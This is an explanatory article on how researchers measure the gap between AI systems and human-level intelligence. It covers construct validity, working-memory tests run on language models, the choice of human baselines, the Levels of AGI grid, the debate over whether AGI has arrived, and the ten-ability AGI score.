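# Measuring how far AI systems fall short of human-level intelligence

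## What does it mean to measure the gap between AI and human intelligence?

Human-level intelligence in an AI system means matching people across the range of cognitive tasks, including reasoning, remembering, understanding language and learning new things. A system that can do this is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI), although definitions differ. Most attempts to measure how close current systems come focus on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models do better than most people at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, so it is hard to say how far they fall short.

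Measuring the gap is also hard because nobody can observe intelligence directly. Researchers have to infer a system's abilities from what it does on particular tasks or from its internal activity, and much of the disagreement about the gap is over how to make these inferences.

### From a concept to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word such as "reasoning". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, with an account of which observable behaviour is relevant to it. The *measurement instruments* are the tasks, instructions and scoring rules, which produce the *measurements*. Separating the levels lets two people who dispute a score find out whether they disagree about the definition or the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues,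 2025) adds the claim that a researcher bases on the score, which is the step that usually causes problems.

Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them, as when someone adds two prices without paper. It is a convenient example because psychologists have standard tests for it, and several groups have run those tests on language models.

Frameworks for measuring the gap can define the same ability differently, as two do with working memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to "maintain, manipulate, and update information in active attention", and splits it into textual, auditory, visual and cross-modal parts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines it as manipulating information internally in service of a goal, and classes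 it as an executive function, one of the abilities that support goal-directed behaviour. Repeating a phone number back counts as working memory under the Hendrycks definition but probably not under the Burnell one, because the person doesn't manipulate the number.

In a digit-span test, a person repeats a list of digits, forwards or backwards. In the *n*-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. With *n* = 2 and the letters G, V, G, the right response to the third letter is "match". Some letters are *lures*, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong distance, such as three places back when *n* = 2.

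The score needs a choice too. Percentage correct flatters anyone who leans towards "no match" when most letters are non-matches. Researchers therefore often use d′, a measure of sensitivity. If H is the share of true matches that receive the answer "match", and F is the share of non-matches that receive the same answer, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. To take an invented case, H = 84% and F = 16% give a d′ of about 2. Someone who gives the same answer every time has H equal to F and a d′ of 0.

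A claim about a gap requires comparing the system's score with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with published human data on 13 psychological tasks. When recalling nine digits in order, the models scored 0.750 and people 0.327. When recalling only three digits in reverse order, the models scored 0.611 and people 0.961. A researcher who used only the first test would report that models are ahead in working memory, and one who used only the second would report the opposite. Hou and colleagues point out that neither result measures capacity, because the digits stay in the model's input throughout. The models' higher score on the first test is correct, but it doesn't show that they hold more in mind than people do.

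How a test is given can matter as much as which task is chosen. In 2-back, Hou and colleagues' models answered "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matching letters on average, against 7% for people. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, ran 2-back on 15 models and found a median of 4%. Gong gave each model three solved examples, showed it the correct answers to earlier letters, and used practice sequences to set a separate cut-off between "match" and "no match" for each model. Hou and colleagues used each model's answers without adjustment and left its own earlier answers in view. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot show what caused the difference. Still, someone could conclude from a 2-back test either that language models make over four times as many of these errors as people or that they make about half as many.

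### Construct validity

A *construct* is the unobservable attribute that a test's makers want to measure, in this case intelligence or one of its component abilities. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about that construct. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that construct validity is at issue whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality with no direct operational definition. Validity is a property of a particular use of a test more than of the test itself. Wallach and colleagues stress that a test with good evidence of validity in one population needs new evidence in another, and language models are a very different population from the people for whom psychologists designed digit span.

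*Content* evidence, one of several kinds that bear on a test's validity, concerns whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct. A written *n*-back test covers only part of working memory as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because it leaves out sounds, images and video. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) warns of benchmarks that sample only the part of an ability that is easy to score.

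*Predictive* evidence concerns what a score predicts. If a working-memory score is meaningful, systems that score higher should also be better at keeping track of a long piece of work. Burnell and colleagues expect such links between abilities and practical performance, but say researchers have yet to demonstrate them.

If two tests measure the same construct, whoever does well on one should tend to do well on the other. This agreement is called *convergent* evidence. Weaker agreement between tests of different constructs is called *discriminant* evidence.

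Scores on two working-memory tests, digit span and *n*-back, correlate modestly (0.317) among 345 people. Across the 54 models in Hou and colleagues' study, the correlation is close to zero (0.076), and the models' scores were consistent enough that random noise does not explain it. This is a reason to be wary of adding a model's two scores together and calling the sum "working memory". The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because when Hou and colleagues tested whether tasks from the same psychological group are more closely related in people than in models, the difference was 0.180, with an interval from −0.102 to 0.371, which includes zero.

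The same difficulty appears well beyond working memory. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are sets of test items with scoring rules. Model rankings agreed about as well between "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks as within each group, although they should agree less if the two labels measured different things. On a subset of benchmarks, sharing an answer format (such as multiple choice, or free text graded by another model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138. Desai and colleagues concede that a single general ability may raise scores on all the benchmarks, in which case similar rankings don't prove that a benchmark has failed. Even so, separate scores need evidence that they measure what their labels claim, and few benchmarks have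 it.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and about a third compared their results with a human baseline. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), gives a likely reason: machine learning researchers seem to go straight from a loose concept to a test, with little explicit definition in between.

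### Performance, learning and mechanism

People use "gap" in three senses and often mistake a result about one for a result about another. A gap in *performance* is a difference in results on given tasks. A gap in *learning* is a difference in how much a system and a person gain from new experience. A gap in *mechanism* is a difference in the internal processes that produce the results.

A system can do very well in performance and badly in learning. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on ten abilities worth ten points each. It took all ten points for mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. A colleague with that profile could do the calculus and would need an introduction every morning. (GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores illustrate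 the distinction better than they describe the present.)

Comparisons of learning can also mislead. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, people hear or read a list of 16 words over several rounds and recall what they can each time. People began at 7.2 words and gained about 1.5 per round, while models began at 13.5 and lost about 0.3 per round. The written list stayed in the models' input, so they were copying it and had nothing to learn. Their scores therefore aren't evidence that they were ahead of people in performance but behind in learning.

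Gong's experiment shows why scores alone cannot establish whether people and language models use the same mechanism. Both get worse as *n* grows, and both mistake lures for matches. At *n* = 2, Gong's models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures in neighbouring positions. Psychologists usually explain people's lure errors as a failure to select the target letter over its competitors. A language model's whole input stays available, so it has no store that could overflow. At each step, a mechanism called *attention* gives every earlier position a weight and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain.

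Gong compared two explanations of the models' errors. Attention may land on the wrong letter, or it may land on the right one but the content of other letters then corrupts the decision. When models missed a true match, attention pointed away from the target in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on *n*. When they mistook a lure for a match, attention usually favoured the lure. Yet at *n* = 2, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, including on most trials that the model got wrong, so the information was present but had little effect on the decision. When Gong intervened on the models, sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of at most 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the non-target letters raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*.

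This is strong evidence about the models, because the interventions changed their behaviour in the direction one explanation predicts. It is weaker evidence about people. Gong notes that the result fits theories in which interference limits human working memory, but the experiment includes no recordings from human brains. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

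### Four families of measure

*Cognitive test batteries* adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Researchers use them to find out which human abilities a system matches and where it falls short. The result is a *cognitive profile*, with a separate score for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues add their ten scores into a total from 0% to 100%. Burnell and colleagues propose ten somewhat different faculties and would report, for each, the share of people whom the system outperforms. They deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so.

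A high score on a battery of tests may reflect what a system took in during training, including items close to those on the test. *Tests of learning* are meant to avoid this problem by using tasks the system has not seen. They measure whether it can learn something new as efficiently as a person with comparable prior knowledge and practice. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the input within a single session, and argue that a robust system would have to retain new skills over time.

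Employers and governments tend to care more about a third question, which is how much of a person's work a system can finish. *Measures of completed work* use whole tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and compare the result with a professional's or record how long a skilled person would need. They are closer to practical consequences than a memory test is, but they mix many abilities together, so a failure is hard to trace to its cause. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues regard measures of completed work as a complement to cognitive tests.

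*Measures of internal features and circuits* are meant to show whether a system reaches its answers through human-like competence or by some other route that gives the same result. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers take to represent a property or concept, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. Gong's study takes this approach. It explains an error well but gives no figure for how far the system is from a person. Nobody has established an internal measure of the gap, and the existing ideas are still proposals.

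### No agreed unit

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how far AI is from human-level intelligence. Burnell and colleagues say that no clear framework exists for measuring progress towards AGI, and they offer theirs as a starting point. Part of the difficulty is that researchers define AGI differently. The psychometric approach defines it as matching a well-educated adult across the main human abilities, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this approach as one family of definitions among others.

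The candidate units for this gap cannot be converted into one another. A test battery gives points or percentiles, while a measure of completed work may give hours of skilled human time. Hou and colleagues divide a model's distance from the human average by the spread among people. A drawback of this method is that the same raw difference counts as a smaller gap where people vary more.

Even within a single test battery, the total score depends on how one combines its parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) plots a curve of scores for each model, because the score changes with the exponent in the formula that combines the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4, from 2023, a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. This 30-point gain doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 covered 30% of the distance to human-level intelligence, because weighting the abilities equally is a choice in favour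 of breadth, and nobody has shown that a point for speed and a point for memory storage represent the same amount of intelligence.

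## Which people, and how many of their abilities, set the standard?

The size of the gap depends on which humans AI is compared with, and definitions of AGI often leave this open. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google's to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" could mean a randomly chosen person, an average over everyone, the best person at each task, or many people together. The definitions that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects vary as widely. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, and another requires an AI that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

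### One score, four baselines

Suppose a test has 100 problems and an AI system solves 70 of them. All the numbers here are invented.

| Human baseline | Problems solved | The AI's 70 is |
|---|---|---|
| Median of a representative sample of adults | 50 | 20 above |
| Median of well-educated adults | 70 | level |
| Median of specialists in the field | 85 | 15 below |
| Problems that at least one of ten specialists solved | 98 | 28 below |

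Any of these four figures could appear in a headline as "human performance", and the system is the same in every row.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require abilities that people usually develop fully in adulthood and through schooling. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers skilled people, because employers don't hire at random. Skilled people are a sensible baseline for judging whether a system could do someone's job. But across many fields, that baseline becomes a composite person who is a good lawyer, a good chemist and a good translator, and no actual human meets that standard.

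The group baseline is the most demanding, partly for an arithmetical reason. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of solving a problem, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 50% chance of solving each problem, one person solves half the problems on average, while at least one member of a group of five equally able people solves 97% of them. Real people tend to get stuck on the same problems, so the actual gain from using a group is smaller.

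The choice of human standard has changed whether a model counts as better than people. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on a very hard mathematics benchmark. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, scored 22%, which was higher than the average team's score but lower than the share of questions that at least one team solved. That combined share counts eight tries at each question, so a fair comparison would also give the model eight tries or make the teams agree on one answer.

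### What a human baseline has to report

An average alone doesn't show how unusual a score is. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a normal curve with an average of 60, and an AI scores 70. The AI outperforms about 98% of people if the standard deviation is 5, but only about 69% if it is 20. Researchers therefore need to publish the full distribution of scores.

The human sample also needs to be large. Burnell and colleagues consider an AI system to match almost anyone if it reaches the 99th percentile of the human sample. They don't use the sample's top score because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. But in a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile still depends on only the best one or two scores.

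Test conditions matter as much as the sample of people. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems get the same tasks, instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. But giving both the same tools is not always right. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because real drivers have them.

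*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, combines several earlier proposals, including recommendations by Wei and colleagues (2025) on human baselines. It asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their score statistics, and the time, resources and incentives they had. Developers must include this information in their own report on the model, not just cite the paper that introduced the benchmark.

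Incentives are on the list because people who are bored, rushed or badly paid score below their ability, which makes an AI look stronger than it is. In one of the standard's illustrations, science undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory test, and the developer treats any model below 60% as lacking expert-level skill. If better motivation would have raised the undergraduates' score to 75%, a model at 65% would trigger further testing even though it is worse than they are. Lack of practice also lowers scores, because people who are still working out the response format lose points for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

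Human baselines can also be too high. The evaluation organisation METR notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that people who attempted one of its task sets had AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

Few published baselines come close to this standard. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares the time people need for problems with what models can do without written reasoning, recruited people through its authors' professional networks. They made 733 attempts, of which 495 succeeded. The paper lists 31 participation entries but doesn't count individual people, because its two data sources share no identifier. It also takes its human times only from correct attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer, those times are too short for the typical participant. Company reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark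 evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is *generality*, the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance.

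| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Toxicity detectors, smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
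| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The authors say their Competent level is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. A September 2025 revision of the paper still lists that level as unachieved, but its example systems are from 2023, so the listing is little evidence about newer ones.

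A general system earns a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many are enough. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%. Yet they also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold below 100%. A hypothetical system that matches the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if it means 90%. Under either definition, a critic could point to the 15 tasks on which it falls short.

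The performance axis has five grades above "no AI", but the generality axis has only two, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, these depend on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. This is an improvement because a system that gains new abilities can move up a level without crossing the contested line between narrow and general, though it doesn't settle which tasks should count.

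### Must an AI have every human ability?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI has already met the standard. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from the fact that individual people have general intelligence although none can do everything. They argue that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. "The debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence," Chen says in Johnson's article about the essay for the university.

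They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They argue that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

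A simple calculation gives them some support. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (and scores followed normal curves), only one in eleven of the people who supply the baseline would meet it.

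This shows that a missing ability doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence, but not that any ability can be missing. Some gaps are common among people, such as knowing no organic chemistry, and others are very rare, such as being unable to remember anything from last week. Todd's case against Chen and colleagues' conclusion rests on the rare kind. He thinks current AI is superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. A standard could allow for the limits of individual people and still exclude such a system, for instance by requiring it to reach at least the 5th percentile on every major ability.

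### Disagreements about the standard

Some of the replies to Chen and colleagues would stand whatever a model scored, because they concern what should count as general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Later they dismiss the objection that AI lacks a body as anthropocentric, since we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions well. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that their own definition is anthropocentric, because the alien might be intelligent and still fail to meet it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their essay, makes a related complaint, that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This is a good complaint, because flexible competence of some kind is a weaker requirement than matching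 people across the range of cognitive tasks, and the evidence for the first doesn't establish the second.

The two sides disagree about autonomy in the same way. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only needed to answer correctly when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Both sides agree about what the models do, so testing the models again wouldn't settle the disagreement.

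Other critics deny that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, uses the old example of an enormous look-up table that stores a good answer to every possible typed input. It would pass any written test without being intelligent. Nobody could build one, but he thinks the example shows that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays.

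Maudlin's point is stronger than Vannacci's. Knowing that a model generates text one piece at a time doesn't explain how it picks the right piece in a hard proof. Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says in Johnson's article that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Vannacci's argument might also apply to people, yet a complete account of how the brain works would presumably not show that they lack intelligence. Morris and colleagues avoid the issue by defining AGI by capabilities alone.

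### Disagreements about evidence

Other objections would no longer apply if systems performed better. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise both kinds. They say that recent claims water down the original meaning of AGI, which is a dispute about the standard. Researchers can test their other objections, which are that current systems are brittle outside curated tests, sensitive to the wording of prompts, poor at long tasks, and dependent on people to set up and check their work.

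Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models often matched people's final ratings of how reliable news sources were, but gave confident answers where people held back because there was little evidence. They treat this as a sign of a different underlying process. It is also a difference in behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would detect it.

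Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite estimates of small productivity gains and a 2025 report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI. A capable system can fail to make money for legal or social reasons, which is why Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

Todd gives a more useful list of weaknesses, because most of the items describe something a person could check:

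- managing work that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- visual navigation, including simple websites and piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system, as when it runs a vending machine
- learning from experience over periods longer than about a week, and knowing how confident to be
- original research and leading a company, where he compares AI with human experts

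Todd wrote about models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since appeared, so each item needs retesting before anyone cites it as a current weakness.

A common answer to lists like this is that the model already has the underlying ability and lacks only the right *harness*, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Todd doubts this, and adds that AGI hasn't been built until someone has built the harness. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test the whole system, although they concede that this makes the same model more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

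## How does a battery of cognitive tests score an AI system?

Building a battery of cognitive tests requires a list of abilities to test. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. By the 2000s, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time had moved towards designs based on it.

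### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this tendency is stronger for some pairs of tests than for others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably knows a lot of history too, but may be only slightly better than average at mentally rotating shapes. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that explains patterns like this with a small number of unobserved abilities, or *factors*.

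Suppose each test depends on one factor, and a *loading* λ measures how closely people's scores follow it. Two tests *i* and *j* that depend on the same factor then have the correlation

*r* = λᵢ × λⱼ

If they depend on different factors, which correlate with each other at φ, the correlation is

*r* = λᵢ × φ × λⱼ

In a hypothetical example, scores on a vocabulary test and a history quiz depend on one factor, while scores on mental rotation and paper folding tests depend on another. If every loading is 0.8 and the two factors correlate at 0.5, scores correlate at 0.64 within each pair of tests and 0.32 across the pairs. Researchers work backwards from the correlations, looking for a few factors that would reproduce them. The method doesn't name the factors, so researchers choose names such as "knowledge" or "visual processing" based on which tests load on each one.

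Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman attributed correlations like the 0.5 between these two factors to a single general ability, *g*, that contributes to all mental work. Raymond Cattell divided *g* into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, what a person has learned. His student John Horn added more broad abilities and denied that *g* exists. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 published a model with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. CHC theory merges Cattell and Horn's work with Carroll's. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) counts about 70 narrow abilities in CHC theory and raises the objection that a theory of human minds may not fit language models at all.

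Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. Almost every adult can find the kettle in their own kitchen, so a test of this would give almost everyone full marks and reveal no factor. CHC theory is therefore good evidence about how people differ, but a machine could lack an ability that the theory omits because all people have it.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

The AGI score covers ten abilities adapted from the broad layer of CHC theory, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues give fluid reasoning no extra weight because, although it predicts people's performance on many other tasks, they don't assume that it does the same for AI systems. By their definition, a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

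| Ability | Components and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
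| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
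| Speed | Ten tasks at 1 each, such as reading, arithmetic and reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is *jagged*, meaning that its scores are very high in some areas and very low in others. It gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else.

At least 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models come from tasks with images or sound: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two in working memory. The tested version of GPT-4 could handle neither images nor sound. Much of the gain therefore came from new kinds of input and output, a different sort of progress from the seven-point gain in reasoning.

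### How a system earns a point

The AGI score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and a person then judges whether the system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. This should keep the definition useful after individual benchmarks go out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals. But if graders use different tests for successive models, it will be hard to tell how much of a change in score comes from the tests rather than the models.

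*A Definition of AGI* usually sets a pass mark where a suitable benchmark exists. A system earns both points for arithmetic if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and also copes with reworded or similar questions. The extra check guards against *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary whose first author also worked on the definition, reports a rate above 30% for GPT-5.

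For induction, the graders use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. The system takes one version in words and another in images. In each format, it gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points for scoring at the 90th percentile or above. A person who scored at the median in both formats would get two of the four points for induction, the same total as GPT-5.

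"A Definition of AGI" refers to "a well-educated adult", but it says that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than a college degree implies. A typical graduate would presumably score below 100%, but nobody knows by how much, because the paper reports totals for two models and no people. GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points, not of a typical graduate's abilities.

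*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the approach for taking its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists had already developed. This prevents a developer from announcing success after doing well on only a few favourable domains. But CHC theory doesn't supply the pass marks, the weights or the versions of the tests for machines. The approach's designers chose these themselves, and the total score depends on their choices.

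### Long-term memory storage

To test storage, the grader gives the system something to remember and then asks about it in a new session, with search and other external tools switched off. In most of the tasks, "48 hours' worth of experiences" come in between. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tasks such as these:

- learning the names and hobbies of several fictional people, then answering "Who is the botanist?"
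- reading a 3,000-word story and later explaining the characters' motives
- learning an invented cipher by name, then using it to encrypt a message
- noticing that a user always wants the Oxford comma, and still using it a week later without a reminder
- reproducing a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram

Both models score zero out of ten points for storage. Training sets a language model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so each new session starts from the same state. The ten points are spread across many tests, but a system with this design would fail almost all of them for the same reason. If a developer added a memory that worked, the score could rise by many points at once.

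Some chat products save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. The rules exclude external tools but don't make clear whether a built-in store of notes counts as one, so a lenient grader might award a few points and a strict one none.

Some of the pass marks are also hard for people to reach. In one task, the system sees a list of 10 to 20 words and, after the 48-hour gap, must name at least 90% of them with few wrong additions. People usually recall only part of a list that long, even right after hearing it once. Most educated adults would probably fail this task, though they would easily pass many of the others.

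### Visual processing

GPT-5 earned two points for perception and two for generating images. It earned none for visual reasoning or for scanning, which includes tracing a path through a maze and counting the fingers on a hand.

Perception covers five tasks: recognising images, describing them, spotting what is odd about them, describing short videos, and spotting videos that show something implausible. A system proficient at one task gets two points, and a system proficient at all five gets four. No score falls in between, so a system that can do four tasks gets the same score as a system that can do only one. The last task was a serious obstacle in 2025. To pass, a system must score 85% on IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta in which the test-taker decides whether a filmed scene is physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance.

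To earn points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, whose tasks include mentally folding shapes, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. On part of one benchmark, SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. People score 88.9% on average. GPT-5 had made up about 60% of the difference between GPT-4o and the average person, but still got no points for visual reasoning.

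A score of zero can therefore mean negligible ability, as it did for the models in memory storage, or a fair amount of ability that fell short of the pass mark, as it did for GPT-5 in visual reasoning.

The three points for generation cover simple natural images, complicated images (such as a horse with eight legs) and short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the comparison with people is loose, because people usually need tools to put a complicated picture they imagine onto paper. They include image generation to test whether a system can turn an abstract idea into something visible.

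### Capability contortions

An AI system can sometimes compensate for weakness in one ability with strength in another. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a *capability contortion*, and their main example is using working memory in place of long-term storage. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. If the window is long enough, a programmer can paste in an entire software project at the start of every session, and the model will answer as if it remembered the project from earlier sessions.

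According to the paper, relying on a very long input is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience. Similarly, a person with amnesia who reread a diary every morning could manage well for a while, but eventually the reading would take all day.

Their other example is search. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up, which improves its answers but hides two separate weaknesses. The model has poor access to what it learned in training, and it lacks a store of private experience that it updates as events unfold, which a search engine can't supply.

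People rely on diaries and search engines too, so using an aid doesn't by itself show that an ability is missing. The practical half of the argument is better, because a substitute that fails on longer tasks leaves a measurable gap in performance. If context windows or saved notes became good enough to support months of work, a model would still be doing something unlike human remembering, but it would no longer be clear that it was worse at the job.

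### The limits of the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of what the score leaves out. The battery's examples are in English, and some assume American culture. It samples only a few areas of knowledge, excludes bodily skill and touch, and isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will automate. They describe equal weighting as one reasonable choice among several. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, raises the same objection to equal weights and adds that the framework tests a system only once.

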